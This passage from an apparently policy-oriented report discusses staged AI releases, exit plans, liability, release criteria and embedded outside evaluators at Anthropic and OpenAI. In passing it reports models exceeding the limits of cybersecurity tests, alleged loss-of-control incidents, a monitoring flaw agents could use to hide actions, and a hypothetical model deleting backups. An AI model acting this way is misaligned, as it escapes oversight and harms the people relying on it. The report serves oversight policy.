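Requiring users to have fallback plans reduces their dependence on a model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have tested exit plans for computing services that support critical functions. A similar rule could cover hospitals and power companies that join a limited release. The best test is to switch the model off for a day and see whether the work continues. These organisations would have to pay for a second supplier or keep staff who can do the work by hand, so the rule makes most sense for users whose failure would harm many others.

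The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch to another provider, but customers still have to test the new model on their own work. A customer that keeps its own test cases can do this much faster. When there is no comparable model to move to, only a fallback to older tools would help.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, independent audits reduced harm more than easier switching did. That is a reason to combine portability with audits rather than rely on portability alone.

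Making a developer liable from the first outside use gives it a reason to keep the trial small, though it doesn't make the model easier to give up. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and supplying a single business partner can count as placing it on the market. Only individuals can claim under these rules, for losses such as injury or damage to personal property, so a bank whose records the model corrupted would have to rely on its contract. Strict liability could also lead a developer to exclude hospitals and other risky users, whose experience might be the most informative.

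### Conditions for wider access

Specific published criteria would let outsiders see whether a developer is ready to widen access. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can't calculate whether a model meets that standard, and the same is true of Anthropic's condition for releasing a Mythos-class model. A more useful condition would state how many tasks partners must complete, how many severe failures are acceptable and who counts them.

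Companies sometimes impose delays or pauses on themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony that the company's safety committee twice formally asked to delay models. The committee's requests for more information caused other delays. The campaign says details of when and why the committee used this power are lacking, so it is unclear whether partners' experience influenced its decisions. Grande (2026) reported that on November 30, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' own pauses while again calling for tighter rules. Both companies could pause under their own standards, which they could also change.

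Criteria based on failures depend on honest incident reports. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems before a release. But California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

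A stronger rule would require partners to report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time. This would act on the fourth link by giving the regulator evidence before the developer can filter it. It would also produce many trivial reports, so the rule would need to define a serious incident clearly, and the regulator would need enough staff to read the reports.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

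Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer, ideally with access close to an employee's. They can observe how the developer uses a model internally before partners or customers have it, and check whether the developer has met its own criteria.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control" and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But anonymous sources told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

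Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

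| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
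| METR at OpenAI | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | Needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved in advance |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
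| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to what Anthropic promised, but OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four good choices but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI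 follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important omission for limited releases, because such a check would show whether a developer had met its conditions for widening access.

The rules on publication are more mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so its work should end around March 2027.

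In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

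Evaluators have also criticised the companies that cooperate with them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so publishing a critical review evidently didn't end the relationship.

Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered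 worse than that of human researchers.

The developers also choose the evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund they don't control, would reduce this conflict of interest.

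Employees must also feel able to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

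Law and technology could make access less dependent on goodwill. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind could not see the evaluator's test questions. Hiding the questions prevents a developer from preparing its model for them.

None of the announced terms lets evaluators delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. A regulator could address this by requiring a public statement from the evaluators before access widens.

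### A schedule for one hypothetical model

The following illustrative schedule, with invented numbers, applies to a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. Access lapses on the stated date unless the regulator renews it or the model has already moved to the next stage.

| Stage | User cap | Evidence required to enter | Access lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 300 employees | Tests for dangerous abilities; embedded evaluators in place | 60 days |
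| Outside testing | 10 organisations, for testing only | Evaluators have tried to defeat the monitoring, and the developer has fixed what they found | 30 days |
| First partners | 50 organisations, none building services for others | Reports from government testers and evaluators; a fallback plan at each partner | 60 days |
| More partners | 300 organisations, serving at most 1 million people | 30,000 partner tasks without a severe failure; a one-day shutdown test at each critical user | 90 days |
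| General availability | None | 300,000 more tasks without a severe failure; a public statement by the evaluators | One year |

If 50 partners each complete 20 tasks a day, they will reach 30,000 tasks in 30 days. If 300 partners then each complete 50 a day, they will reach 300,000 in another 20 days. General availability could therefore come 50 days after the first partner starts, slightly less than the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Reaching the first target without a severe failure gives 95% confidence that such failures happen in fewer than about one in 10,000 tasks. For the second target, the limit is about one in 100,000. Both figures assume that partners' tasks resemble those of later users and that partners notice and report every severe failure.

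Suppose the model deletes a partner's backups on day 20 of the first partner stage. The partner reports this to the regulator and the developer, and the count returns to zero. If the developer repairs the fault by day 25, the partners can complete 30,000 new tasks by day 55. If the repair takes until day 35, they won't finish until day 65, so the developer must ask for a renewal or the partners must switch to their fallback plans on day 60.

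The caps also limit the total loss that withdrawal would cause. In the earlier example, where each partner would lose 1, withdrawal after one warning was right only if the total loss was below 140. With 300 partners, the average loss would have to fall below about 0.47 for withdrawal to be right, which is why the shutdown tests come before the expansion to 300.

On day 40, a rival might release an open-weight model with the same hacking skills. Keeping the original model from attackers would then prevent much less harm, so the regulator could relax the limits meant to do that. The regulator should still require a repair if the original model deletes backups, because the rival's release doesn't fix that fault.

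The schedule would need far more staff than the American testing centre has. If five developers each put two models a year through it, the regulator would make 50 decisions a year, not counting renewals. The centre's annual budget would allow $200,000 for each, about a seventh of the earlier estimate of the cost of repeating OpenAI's attack testing of GPT-5.6. The regulator could charge developers for reviews, as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies, or rely on evaluators' work and check only part of it.
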